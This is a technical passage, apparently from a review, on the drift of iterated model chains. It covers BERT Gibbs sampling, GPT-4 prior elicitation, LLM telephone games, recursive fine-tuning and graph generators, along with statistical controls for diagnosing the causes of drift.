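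A simpler version of the chain visits the words in a fixed order. But BERT learns the probabilities for each position separately, so they may be inconsistent. Suppose a sentence has two words, each either "yes" or "no". Given the first word, the model makes the second match it 90 percent of the time. Given the second, it makes the first match only 10 percent of the time. No distribution over sentences has both properties. If each pass redraws the first word and then the second, 90 percent of the finished sentences match. In the opposite order, 10 percent do. If each step picks the position at random, half of them match.

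Yamakoshi and colleagues pick the word to resample at random because this gives the chain one long-run distribution, whereas fixed orders can give several. They also rely on an earlier proof that the chain's distribution approaches that of the training text as the model's gap-filling probabilities become accurate. Differences between the chain's sentences and the training text therefore show what BERT gets wrong.

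The result is still a compromise when the probabilities conflict. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, extend the method to models that write from left to right, and note that the end state generally differs from what the model writes in a single pass. The end state isn't necessarily more biased. When they asked the base version of Llama-3.1-8B for random whole numbers from 0 to 99, separate answers were far from uniform, while a chain that redrew one of 16 numbers at a time came much closer to uniform.

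BERT chains also get stuck. For example, once a sentence contains "Papua New Guinea", no single word of the name is likely to change. Some of Yamakoshi and colleagues' chains repeated the same sentence for 5,000 epochs (an epoch covers several replacements). The researchers therefore gave the chain a 0.1 percent chance per epoch of restarting from a fully masked sentence. They discarded the first 1,000 epochs and kept one sentence in every 500. This left 5,000 sentences of 11 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). They compared these with sentences of the same length from BERT's training text.

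The chain produced slightly too many nouns and too few verbs and prepositions. Parentheses and constructions built from nouns, such as "Bill, my brother", were too common, while contractions such as "'s" and "'d" were too rare. Related words were also slightly closer together than in the training text. Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that BERT is biased towards simple noun phrases. The procedure may also contribute, since one noun can often replace another without changes to the rest of the sentence, whereas a new verb may need a new preposition.

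The choice of sampler affects the results. Yamakoshi and colleagues also ran a Metropolis–Hastings chain, which proposes the same replacements but accepts or rejects each one based on a score for the whole sentence. The rank correlation between word frequencies in the samples and in the training text was 0.75 for the first chain and 0.48 for the second. Only the second produced too many names such as Nina and Jones. Both chains used the same frozen network, so an evaluator who ran only the second would have wrongly attributed the excess names to BERT.

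Matching word statistics didn't make the sentences sensible. About 1,000 people rated sentences from 0 ("very weird") to 100 ("completely natural"). Short sentences from the random-position chain scored about 10 points below sentences from Wikipedia. Long ones scored even lower, although length made no difference to the ratings of Wikipedia sentences. One low-scoring example was "The west section is a fig octagon." Length, grammar counts and BERT's own scores together explained only about a fifth of the variation in the ratings, so a test that tracked only these measures would have missed most of what people found strange.

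### Chaining GPT-4's estimates

Although sampling text from GPT-style models doesn't require a chain, Zhu and Griffiths used one to investigate GPT-4's assumptions about quantities in the world. In the coin version, each prompt gave the number of heads in ten flips and requested a prediction for another 100. If GPT-4 predicted 70 heads, a program simulated ten new flips of a coin with a 70 percent chance of heads, and the next prompt included the result. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds, with starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

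By the last round, most estimates were close to 0 or 1. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this U-shaped distribution as GPT-4's prior, an expectation that a coin nearly always lands the same way. They noted that similar experiments with people had produced a distribution like it.

The same method was used for lifespans, film revenues, the reigns of pharaohs and other quantities. For lifespans, GPT-4 received a man's current age and predicted how old he would get. The program then drew a new current age between 1 and that prediction for the next round. For pharaohs' reigns, the result was more accurate than that of people, who tend to assume modern lifespans. The method also gave median dates for events whose timing GPT-4 often declines to predict when asked directly. The median for superhuman AI was 2042.

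Only the chains about cause and effect were checked to see whether the end state was really a prior. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 for further judgements about genes and proteins, then predicted its answers using Bayesian models with different priors. For causes that produce an effect, predictions from the chain's prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the chain's prior had a slightly larger average error. This is weak support for treating the end state as a prior, since a flat prior requires no experiment.

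They list the coin chains as converged after one round, although the U shape formed gradually. The Mann–Whitney test, which they used to judge convergence in the chains about causes, could explain this. It mainly detects whether a distribution has moved up or down, so it can miss coins spreading equally from around 0.5 towards both ends.

### The false prior

A maximum-likelihood learner, which uses no prior over coin biases, can produce the same U shape because its chains get stuck at 0 or 1. With ten flips per round and Zhu and Griffiths's starting values, about two thirds of these chains would be stuck by round 12.

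Cui and Yu therefore repeated the coin chains on six other models at a temperature of 1, starting from 0 to 10 heads. If a model acts as a maximum-likelihood estimator, where its chains end should depend on where they start.

| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All heads or all tails | Yes, as for maximum likelihood |
| GPT-4o | All heads | No |
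| Gemma-2-2B | Away from all heads | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A hump around one half | No |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mostly few heads | No |

GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly like a maximum-likelihood estimator. Cui and Yu didn't retest GPT-4, so its apparent U-shaped prior may or may not be real.

GPT-4o's chains ended at all heads from every start, but Cui and Yu don't interpret this as a sign of a genuine prior. They found that the model avoids predicting zero heads, which can produce the same result without a prior that coins always land heads. Suppose a model always repeats the observed share of heads, except that it predicts 5 in 100 after seeing none. Its chains can leave 0 but never leave 1, so they all eventually end at 1.

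A learner whose prior favors heavily biased coins can also look like a maximum-likelihood estimator for many rounds. Guo and colleagues cite a prior of roughly Beta(0.03, 0.03) from Reali and Griffiths's work on people. If a learner samples from the posterior under that prior, with ten flips per round, the gap between the expected probability of heads and one half is multiplied by 10/10.06 each round. After 12 rounds, 93 percent of the gap remains, and it takes about 116 rounds to halve. Dependence on the starting value therefore shows that the model is a maximum-likelihood estimator only if the chain is long enough to rule out a strong U-shaped prior.

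Asking the model the same question 100 times would be quicker than running a chain, and would have been a sensible first step in testing GPT-4. After seven heads in ten flips, a maximum-likelihood estimator gives 70 every time, while posterior samples under the extreme prior above would typically vary by about 14 points around 70.

The lifespan chains are easier to interpret because the maximum-likelihood answer is absurd. A current age of 40 is most probable if the lifespan is also 40. Since the program then draws a younger age, a learner that answered this way would roughly halve the predicted lifespan each round, so that its predictions fell to early childhood within about six rounds. All six models instead settled on similar distributions from every start, so they must use some knowledge of how long people live. The same model can evidently act as a maximum-likelihood estimator on one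 question and use a prior on another.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and a search of preprints found no repetition of the coin chains on current models. *BayesBench* (2026) includes a related test, in which a model sees coin flips one at a time and predicts the next. The test compares the model's probability of heads with that of a Bayesian with a flat prior. Because it measures only an average, a learner that always answers with the posterior mean and one that samples from the posterior would both pass, even though their chains end in different distributions.

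### Rewriting and retelling

Other frozen loops pass on whole texts, as in the children's game of telephone. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) told a model to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue a text, then gave the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction. They used six models and 20 starting texts, with five chains of 50 rounds for each combination. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length in every round.

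They describe the results in terms of attractors, which are values that texts move towards from different starts. To find one, they fit a straight line:

final value = I + s × starting value.

The attractor is the value that the line leaves unchanged, I/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. Suppose texts with a score of 2 end at 3.8 and texts with a score of 8 end at 6.2. Then s is 0.4, I is 3, the attractor is at 5 and its strength is 0.6. If the same rule held for another 50 rounds, the scores would move to 4.5 and 5.5.

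Toxicity had the strongest attractor and fell to nearly zero within a few rounds. Attractors were stronger under looser instructions, with "continue" the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B made them longer. First-round differences between models did not always last. When the instruction was to take inspiration, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first but more toxic after nine rounds.

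A fitted straight line gives an attractor whenever its slope is between −1 and 1, so it isn't surprising that Perez and colleagues found one for every combination. The method also assumes a single attractor. For the two Llama models, positivity values split into two groups, and a line fitted to two groups can put the attractor between them, where hardly any texts end up. Plotting the final values would reveal this problem.

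The attractors partly reflect training. Perez and colleagues compared base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, and found that the fine-tuned versions' attractors were shorter and more difficult texts. An attractor's strength also depends on the instruction and temperature, so the attractor is a property of the whole set-up, not just the model. Perez and colleagues avoid calling it a prior.

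Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran longer chains on a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They wrote ten short texts on artificial sweeteners with the same content but different degrees of certainty, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". Each text went through 100 chains of 100 rounds. The texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 assertiveness scale and ended around 4.4. The range shrank by 87.5 percent, which corresponds to an attractor strength of roughly 0.9.

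Cautious texts became more assertive and assertive ones more cautious, so a general tendency to drop hedges can't explain the result. After 100 rounds, texts that began assertive still averaged slightly higher (4.5) than those that began cautious (4.3). All ten texts covered the same topic, and texts on another topic might settle at a different level.

Their other results depend more on the prompt. A 195-word news article shrank to about 50 words and kept roughly 9 of its 26 facts. Place names survived, while quotations and hedges mostly disappeared within three rounds. But the instruction in every round was to share "the important parts", which is a request for a summary. Measuring how much of the loss comes from the model would require repeating the chain with an instruction to pass on everything.

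Sampler settings determine whether a rewriting chain settles. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences 50 times in succession. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, the chains soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". At a temperature of 0.7, the same models produced many more distinct sentences.

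Cycles like Qwen's can mislead an evaluator who looks only at local drift. Local drift stays above zero because each sentence differs from the one before, even though the model is only repeating earlier sentences. Comparing each round with the one two rounds earlier reveals a cycle of two, and checking for exact repeats of any earlier output also catches longer cycles.

### Ten rounds of fine-tuning

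Guo and colleagues ran the most detailed retrained loop for language, using LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models from 2023. They applied four measures that cover different levels of language.

In most languages, the frequency of a word is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank to the power α, where α, the Zipf exponent, is near 1. The tenth most common word therefore appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Over ten rounds of LLaMA-2, α fell from 1.07 to 0.82. Guo and colleagues interpret this as narrowing, but a lower exponent means that the text uses words more evenly. With the vocabulary sizes they report, the fitted law implies that the most common word would make up about 13 percent of the source text and only 4 percent of the text in round ten. The number of different words fell by half, from 28,412 to 14,209, which is much clearer evidence that the vocabulary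 narrowed.

Morphological regularity is the share of regular forms, such as "walked", among the forms of 200 selected verbs. It rose from 0.62 to 0.87 in English and also rose in German and Turkish. Rare irregular verbs changed first. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by round three, while "went" mostly remained until round ten.

Construction entropy measures how evenly a text uses 50 types of sentence structure. If p is the share of each type, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, with a maximum of 5.6 bits when all 50 are equally common. By round ten, the entropy was 3.1 bits, equivalent to about nine equally common types. The rarest quarter of the types kept 32 percent of its original entropy, and the most common quarter kept 88 percent. Rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was Mary who left" disappeared early, while plain statements remained.

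The fourth measure is a correlation between form and meaning. For many pairs of sentences, a program measures how much the meanings differ, based on who does what to whom, and counts the changes needed to turn one grammatical pattern into the other. "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The nurse handed a cup to the patient" are close in both meaning and form. A high rank correlation means that sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar forms. In LLaMA-2, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in round three and then fell to 0.31 by round ten. It changed in almost the same way in Mistral.

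Guo and colleagues consider this rise and fall their most important result. In the theory they test, learners first make a language more systematic because systematic languages are easier to learn. If nobody has to communicate with the language, it then keeps getting simpler until it can express very little. They argue that ordinary model collapse would produce only a decline.

Guo and colleagues used chains started from artificial text to try to rule out that the rise comes only from removing irregularities. In these chains, the correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. That rise is a third as large as the one from ordinary text, and no larger than the differences between individual chains in round ten. The control is therefore consistent with both explanations, and removing irregularities may account for much of the original rise. The similar end points, 0.31 and 0.33, are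 better evidence that the source text stops mattering.

### What the filters added

In two further conditions, Guo and colleagues kept only 70 percent of the generated passages in each round. The correlation still fell to 0.33 when they chose the passages at random, but it ended at 0.48, slightly above the source, when they kept the best ones. To select the best, they used a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, to score each passage on whether a reader could answer questions about it, whether it contradicted itself, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. They conclude that pressure to communicate preserves structure, as it does in experiments with people.

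The random filter rules out the smaller amount of text as the cause of the improvement. But the quality filter also brings a larger model's biases into every round, and any bias toward ordinary, coherent English might have had the same effect. Replacing the scorer with Flan-T5-XL, a model from another family, gave 0.47, so the result doesn't depend on one scorer. A more direct control would skip the communication test and keep the 70 percent of passages to which the larger model assigns the highest probability. If the correlation still held up, communication would not be the reason for it.

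Models and people develop different kinds of language even when they have to communicate. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had pairs of people and pairs of Llama 3 70B models play a naming game with invented words. One player named a set of coloured shapes, and the other had to pick it out from four options. Both kinds of pair learned to communicate reliably, but the models' languages varied less and used the same word for different things more often. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also warn that form–meaning correlations can miss structure in languages with synonyms or free word order. A fall in the correlation therefore doesn't prove that a language has become less systematic.

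### A measure that rises because everything collapses

The correlation between form and meaning can rise even as a language shrinks to a few repeated sentences. Suppose half of a model's output is "It rained" and the other half is "Mary gave a book to John". Any two sentences are then either identical in both form and meaning or different in both, so the correlation is 1.

Guo and colleagues guard against this by calculating the effective rank of the forms and of the meanings, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. From the start to round three, the rank fell only from 12.4 to 12.1 for meanings and from 9.8 to 9.2 for forms. A second measure of structure, which leaves out collapsed positions, rose and fell in the same rounds. So did the model's accuracy on a separate test of translating new sentences into logical formulas, which rose from 34 to 39 percent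 and then fell to 21.

These checks make it unlikely that collapse caused the early rise. It is less clear whether collapse caused the later fall, because by round ten the ranks had dropped to 7.2 and 4.8, and a correlation often weakens when there is less variation. The accuracy test doesn't have this problem, so it is the better evidence for a real loss. Elsewhere, the paper reports a fall in effective rank from 8.3 to 4.1, which matches neither series.

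### Sampler settings or learner bias

Guo and colleagues' temperature of 0.8 and 95 percent cut-off both favour common choices, so their runs at other temperatures matter a great deal.

| LLaMA-2, unfiltered | Source | Round 10, temperature 0.5 | Round 10, temperature 0.8 | Round 10, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zipf exponent | 1.07 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Morphological regularity | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
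| Construction entropy (bits) | – | 2.61 | 3.14 | 3.52 |
| Form–meaning correlation | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

At a temperature of 1, regularity still rises three quarters as much as it does at 0.8, so temperature can't be the main cause of the rise. The correlation falls by 0.04 instead of 0.10, so more than half of its decline depends on the temperature.

Guo and colleagues interpret a low temperature as a narrower bottleneck that speeds up the same process. The peak came earlier at lower temperatures, in round two at 0.5 and in round four at 1.0. If they are right, the chain at temperature 1 should eventually fall to about 0.31 or below. If temperature itself shifts the end point, the chain should level off above that. Ten rounds are too few to distinguish these possibilities, so this chain needs to run for perhaps 30 rounds.

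The paper reports no run without the cut-off, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. The cut-off removes up to 5 percent of the probability at each token, which amounts to up to ten choices in a passage of 200 tokens. Rare constructions often begin with an unlikely word, so we expect the cut-off alone to eliminate the rarest ones first. Guo and colleagues point out that the loss of rare constructions follows a curve very similar to one from research on people, but they don't test what curve the cut-off would produce by itself.

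The spread of regular verb forms is the hardest result to explain by the sampler settings. Both settings favour whichever form is already more common, which for a verb like "go" is the irregular one. The spread of "wringed" therefore seems to reflect a real bias in the learner. Oddly, though, regularity was highest at the lowest temperature, where common irregular forms should have had the greatest advantage. The overall share of regular forms could also rise because the generated text used fewer irregular verbs, so counting the regular and irregular forms of each verb separately would help.

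Two additional experiments would separate the effects of the sampler from those of the learner fairly well. The first would run a set of chains at temperature 1 with no cut-off. The second would need only one round and no training. It would compare text the untouched base model generates at temperature 0.8 with a 95 percent cut-off to text it generates at temperature 1 with no cut-off. Any difference between the two samples would come from the sampler alone.

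## Finding the cause when a chain drifts

A chain can drift because of a bias in the fit, a model family too narrow to represent the source, sampling noise, the sampler settings or a software fault. Eight controls help distinguish these causes, though most are better at ruling a cause out than at proving one.

### The noise floor

Any two graphs from the same model differ by chance. To find out how much, an evaluator fits the model to the source once, draws many graphs from it, and measures the distances between them. The average distance is called the within-ensemble graph distance. *Network comparison and the within-ensemble graph distance* estimates it for 20 distance measures, using 1,000 independent pairs of graphs per parameter setting. With that many pairs, the error in the average is about 3 percent of the spread of the individual distances. With 100 pairs it is 10 percent, which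 is good enough for most chains.

If local drift from round two onwards stays at or below this floor, chance alone can explain the difference between successive graphs. If it is well above the floor, the fitted model itself must be changing.

The floor is too low a threshold for judging cumulative drift. The edge counts of two independent Erdős–Rényi copies of Clique-Ring typically differ by about 85. After ten rounds of refitting, chance alone typically moves the edge count about 190 away from the source's, even though the model is not biased toward more or fewer edges.

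The floor also changes as the chain drifts. For degree distributions in dense random graphs, it peaks when half of all pairs have an edge and falls to zero as the graph becomes complete. At a fixed average degree, the degree floor falls as graphs grow, while the floor for portrait divergence shows no consistent trend. A Kronecker chain that keeps getting denser therefore needs its floor remeasured every few rounds, using draws from the latest fitted model.

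For models that produce sets of graphs, each comparison should use sets of the same size as those in the chain. Krimmel and colleagues also recommend subsampling, or recomputing a distance on random subsets of the data to see how much it varies.

### Shift and spread across chains

Running many chains lets us separate a shift in the average, which a bias causes, from the scatter around it. In an invented example, we run 50 chains of ten rounds each and compute the natural logarithm of each chain's final edge ratio. This logarithm is zero if the edge count has not changed. The 50 values have a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.15.

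The standard error of the mean is 0.15/√50 = 0.021, so the mean is 2.8 standard errors above zero. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.017 to 0.103, or about 2 to 11 percent more edges. Someone looking at single chains could easily miss this increase, because about 17 of the 50 would end with fewer edges than the source. Per round, the shift is 0.006 and the noise is 0.15/√10 = 0.047, eight times as large.

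If the bias is constant and the noise is independent, the mean at round five should be about 0.03 and the standard deviation about 0.11. If the standard deviation has stopped growing by round ten, something is pulling the chains towards a centre.

The choice of average can affect whether chains appear to drift. Suppose five chains end with 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 2.8 times their original variance (again invented). The mean is 1.0, which looks like no drift. The median is 0.6, and the geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms, is 0.75.

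The mean may not be reliable even with thousands of chains. Xu and colleagues derive a formula for the average squared error of a repeatedly refitted variance. With 100 samples per round, the formula gives about 20,000 after 500 rounds. Their 10,000 simulated chains averaged only a little over 12,000, presumably because the chains with the largest errors are too rare to appear among them.

Medians and logarithms have the opposite weakness, because noise alone can lower them, as it does with the shrinking bell curve. If the mean of a statistic holds steady while its median falls, noise is the first cause to check. In the edge example, noise lowers the average logarithm by only about 0.001 per round, so it cannot explain the rise.

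### Sample size

Drift from noise slows when each round has more samples. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the number of rounds a bell curve takes to lose its spread grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. They also show that a word that occurs λ times in the source has a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/k) of surviving k rounds. A word that occurs ten times therefore has at least a 63 percent chance of surviving ten rounds. In a corpus ten times as large, where the word occurs 100 times, the same lower bound applies to 100 rounds.

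The control is a second set of chains with ten times as many samples. If these chains drift at the same rate, neither noise nor a weak prior is the main cause. If they drift more slowly, both remain possible, because more data also weaken a prior's influence, as with the coin.

How much the drift should slow with more samples depends on the statistic. With ten times as many samples, the logarithm of a bell curve's variance falls a tenth as fast, but the typical displacement of its mean shrinks only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

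In text, increasing the sample size can slow drift even less. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) analyses data whose frequencies follow a power law with exponent β, as word frequencies roughly do. Each round adds an error proportional to the sample size raised to the power −(1 − 1/β). With β = 2, ten times the samples again reduce this error by a factor of 3.2. With β = 1.07, the Zipf exponent of the source text that Guo and colleagues used, the reduction is only 14 percent. A language-model chain that hardly slows with more samples may therefore still be losing rare words to sampling noise.

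### Starting point

An evaluator can also start chains on both sides of the suspected end state. If graphs seem to settle at a clustering of 0.4, one group might start at 0.1 and another at 0.7. A third group can start at 0.4, where it should stay.

Cui and Yu used this comparison on their coin chains. They acknowledge that agreement between starts is weaker evidence than disagreement, since a deterministic rule could also lead chains from every start to the same place.

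In a short chain, the starting point can still appear to matter, so the trend in the gap between groups is more informative than the final gap. A steadily shrinking gap suggests that the chains are converging on the same result, whereas maximum-likelihood fits of a coin would keep the gap between the group averages constant.

### Sampler settings

The next control changes one sampling setting at a time, such as the temperature, cut-off, guidance or number of denoising steps, and keeps the model and training the same. This is necessary because the way images are sampled can affect their bias. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) compared two samplers for diffusion models on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. The sampler from an earlier improved diffusion model shifted the images' attributes further from the training data than DDIM, a faster alternative. The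 researchers used DDIM in their main experiments to get less biased images.

Vats and colleagues matched the sample budgets and sampler schedules of their diffusion chains, which makes the chains easier to compare. A shared setting could still push all of them the same way, so a sweep over the settings is still needed.

For text, the sweep should include a run at temperature 1 with no cut-off, because any drift that remains in that run can't come from either setting. For diffusion models without fresh data, the early-stopping theorem implies that if early stopping is the cause, halving the stopping time should make round 20 look like round 10 did at the original stopping time.

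### Data from the model's own family

The sixth control starts the chain from data that the model itself generated with known parameters, so a misfit cannot cause any drift. If the usual jump in round one disappears, the model family was too narrow for the original source. If the chain drifts as fast as before, something other than a misfit is causing the drift.

Because the parameters are known, the evaluator can also check whether the fit recovers them. The published Kronecker matrices show that it does not in any round, so limits on what Kronecker graphs can represent cannot fully explain the growth in edges.

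With a neural network, a source drawn from the first trained model already reflects one fit and one pass through the sampler. A chain that starts from this source may drift less simply because it starts closer to its end state.

### A planted bias

Before trusting the loop to find an unknown bias, it makes sense to see whether it finds a known one. In *Testing MCMC code*, Grosse and Duvenaud (2014) recommend a similar check for statistical software, which is to introduce a small bug on purpose and confirm that the test fails.

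In the example with 50 chains, the evaluator could learn roughly how small a bias the set-up can detect by adding extra edges to every generated graph. Adding 1 percent more edges each round should raise the average logarithm by about 0.10 after ten rounds. This is nearly five standard errors, so the bias should be easy to detect. Adding 0.2 percent each round would raise the average by only 0.02, less than one standard error, and would probably go unnoticed.

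The planted bias has to act in every round. Roe and colleagues gave a model a trait only once, at the start, and the trait often failed to grow. Such a failure does not show that the loop is insensitive to bias.

Planting can also confirm the size of a drift. If removing 0.6 percent of the edges in every round stops the rise in the example, the estimate was about right, but the cause of the drift is still unknown.

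### Software faults and Geweke's test

When every fit draws from the posterior, the loop converges to the prior. In *Getting it right* (2004), the economist John Geweke turned this property into a test for programs that draw parameters from a posterior. The test generates parameters and data in two ways. The first draws parameters from the prior and then data from those parameters. The second is a fit-and-regenerate loop that alternates between the program under test and the data generator. If the program is correct, the average of any statistic should be the same for both methods, apart from chance. Geweke used the test to find and correct errors in two published articles.

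For the coin with the prior Beta(1,1), the program should draw the probability of heads from Beta(1 + x, 1 + N − x) after x heads in N tosses. If a programmer mistakenly types Beta(1 + x, 2 + N − x), the average estimate after 50 heads in 100 tosses is 0.495 instead of 0.500, too small a difference to notice. But in the loop, the average probability of heads converges to 1/3 instead of 1/2.

Grosse and Duvenaud give a similar example, in which 0.51 replaces 0.5 in the formula for a variance. The variance is about 2 percent too large after one fit and 4 percent after two, and it soon explodes. They suggest using few data points so that the chain converges faster.

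They also point out that the test doesn't show where the fault is, so they check each small piece of code first. The faulty coin program shows how serious this limitation is, because it behaves exactly like a correct program with the prior Beta(1,2). We can detect the fault with this test only because we know which prior we intended, and nobody knows the prior of a neural network.

When the fit does not draw from a posterior, a simpler check tests part of the software. The evaluator replaces the model with a function that returns its input unchanged and runs the rest of the loop. Any change in the data must then come from saving, loading, converting or cleaning them. For example, a program might silently drop isolated nodes.

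### Why not just repeat the first round?

A serious objection to running chains at all is that we could use the parametric bootstrap instead, a standard way to estimate the bias of a fitting method. We would fit the model to the source, draw 500 datasets from that fitted model, refit the model to each, and compare the average of the new parameters with the old ones. The 500 refits can run at the same time, and because every dataset comes from the same known parameters, errors don't build on each other.

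For a constant bias, the objection is correct. With the hypothetical model that produces 2 percent too many edges, ten separate first copies of Clique-Ring have an average excess of 70 edges and a chance error of 60/√10 = 19, a ratio of 3.7. One chain of ten rounds has an excess of 770 edges and a chance error of roughly 200, a ratio of 3.9. Both designs generate ten graphs and provide practically the same evidence, because the chain increases the noise about as much as the bias.

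Later rounds help when the bias depends on the data. For example, two invented models could each start from a source with a clustering of 0.50. In every round, Model A moves the clustering a tenth of the remaining distance toward 0.30, while Model B reduces it by 4 percent of its current value.

| Round | Clustering, model A | Clustering, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
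| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Repeating the first round could not distinguish these models, because both lose 0.02 at the source. We could repeat the bootstrap at other values of clustering, but graphs differ in thousands of ways and we wouldn't know which ones to try. The chain produces the graphs that the model's own errors lead to. In BUGGE's chain on Clique-Ring, for instance, it became clear only in later rounds that five-cliques would take over. The first round can even be misleading. Perez and colleagues found that the less toxic of two language models became the more toxic one after nine rounds.

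By round ten, the total drift combines the biases at ten different datasets with accumulated noise and whatever the sampler added, so the causes are hard to separate. A reasonable compromise is to run the chains first, then take the fitted models from rounds one, five and ten and run a bootstrap of perhaps 50 refits on each. This shows how the bias changes across rounds without letting the noise build up.

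### Models that behave like samplers

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) tested how well an error measured once at the source predicts the error in later rounds. In their loop, the inputs stay real and the model supplies only the labels or the rest of a sentence. Each round adds m human-made and k model-made examples to all earlier data.

They call a learning algorithm uniformly faithful with error δ if the bias of its outputs differs from that of its training data by at most δ, whatever the labels in those data. If the error does not grow with the size of the dataset, the total amplification can never exceed

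(m + k)/m × δ.

With 80 percent model-made examples the limit is 5δ, and with 50 percent it is 2δ. Khelifa and colleagues get results of a similar form for diffusion models, with fresh data limiting how far each round's error accumulates. In a chain with replacement, m is zero, so the formula gives no limit and even a small δ could add up indefinitely.

Models whose outputs behave like samples from their training data have a small δ. Suppose two thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of photographs are labeled "nurse" and one third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two groups. A classifier that always picks the most probable label labels every new worker a nurse. If the next dataset contains equal numbers of old and new labels, the share of nurses rises from 67 to 83 percent. A model that draws labels at random in the learned proportions keeps the share at 67 percent.

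In the experiments, an image classifier started with data in which half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds with 80 percent model-made labels, the share of dog predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points, well within the limit. A second model labelled people in photographs of activities with a female majority. The source data was 70 percent female, but its first version already predicted 90 percent. Because this error was so large, the limit soon reached 100 percent, and the predictions reached 97 percent in 16 rounds.

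The third experiment fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The source had an average of 0.1 per text. The average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with random sampling and a top-p cut-off of 0.9, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial texts and outputs the best one. The beam-search result exceeded the limit for this number of rounds.

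One measurement at the source therefore gave a good prediction in most cases, which supports the objection. But Taori and Hashimoto measured δ only for the first model, and they note that this can underestimate δ because faithfulness has to hold for every dataset the loop might produce. The prediction failed for beam search, which does not meet the conditions of the theorem.

They also made beam search more stable by training the model for five times as many steps, until it overfitted. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the share of memorised output rose from 11 to 25 percent and the text became less coherent.

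### From pattern to cause

Some causes can't be told apart even after all eight controls. When the prior is unknown, an undetected fault in the fitting code can look exactly like a bias. The effects of noise and a weak prior both shrink with larger samples, and both can lead chains from every starting point to the same place. In a frozen loop, the evaluator also can't separate the effects of the architecture from those of the training data without testing a second model trained on different data.

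| Observed pattern | Likely cause | What it could still be |
|---|---|---|
| Chains scatter evenly around the source, less so with larger samples | Sampling noise | A bias too small for this number of chains |
| The median falls while the mean stays level | Sampling noise | A weak lean in the fit |
| The average shifts to the same place from every start, more slowly with larger samples | A prior or another lean in the fit | Noise that removes variety, or a small fault in the fitting code |
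| One jump in round one, which disappears with data from the model's own family | A family too narrow for the source | A fit that fails only on this source |
| The drift changes with temperature, cut-off or stopping time | Sampler settings | A lean in the fit that the setting strengthens |
| Equally fast drift at every sample size and setting, even with data from the model's own family | A fit that does not recover its own parameters | A software fault |
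| The end state depends on the start | Maximum-likelihood fitting, or copying of training data | A chain that is too short |
| The data change even when a copying function replaces the model | A software fault outside the model | A second cause on top of the fault |

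## What it means when a chain does not drift

A flat curve does not show that a generator is a good model, because a program that only copies its input also produces one. Aguinaga and Weninger define a generator's robustness as its ability to keep learning and regenerating the same model, and Sikdar and colleagues write that a hypothetically perfect model would never deviate from its source. The 2016 paper's example of perfection is Θ = G, where the parameters are the graph itself. A program that saves the graph to a file and loads it again meets this definition, as does the copying function that an evaluator substitutes for the model to look for software faults.

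Even a good model's chain can wander from its source by chance. If the source is a graph drawn from an Erdős–Rényi model, no other model can suit the data better, yet the edge count still varies randomly over the rounds. A good model's chains should scatter around the source without shifting away from it on average. If they scatter much less than two real datasets of the same kind differ, the model is probably copying the source.

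This criticism affects only the models that pass the test. A drifting chain can be informative whatever one thinks of this ideal.

### CNRG and the ring of cliques

The node grammar CNRG returned exact copies of Clique-Ring for 50 rounds. It seems to have captured the structure of the clique but copied the ring. Its two rules reduce a graph of 3,500 edges to a clique with 6 edges and a ring with 500, which suggests that it captured some structure. But the starting rule contains the entire ring of 500 placeholders, and the two rules can produce only one graph, apart from node labels, which suggests copying.

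BUGGE drifted on the same source because its rules allowed cliques of any size. The test therefore gave the better result to the grammar that could not produce anything new.

Running the chain for longer can't show whether CNRG has modelled Clique-Ring's structure or copied the graph, because Clique-Ring contains no randomness and both would give the same result. A better test would use a source with some variation, made by removing an edge from each of 100 randomly chosen cliques. If CNRG copies, it would return the damaged cliques in the same 100 places around the ring. If it models the structure, it would return roughly 100 damaged cliques in new places, and their number would vary by about 9 from one draw to the next. CNRG would then no longer reproduce its source exactly, but the result would be evidence that it models the structure. For the same reason, its slow drift on real networks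 is better evidence that it models something than its exact copies of Clique-Ring are.

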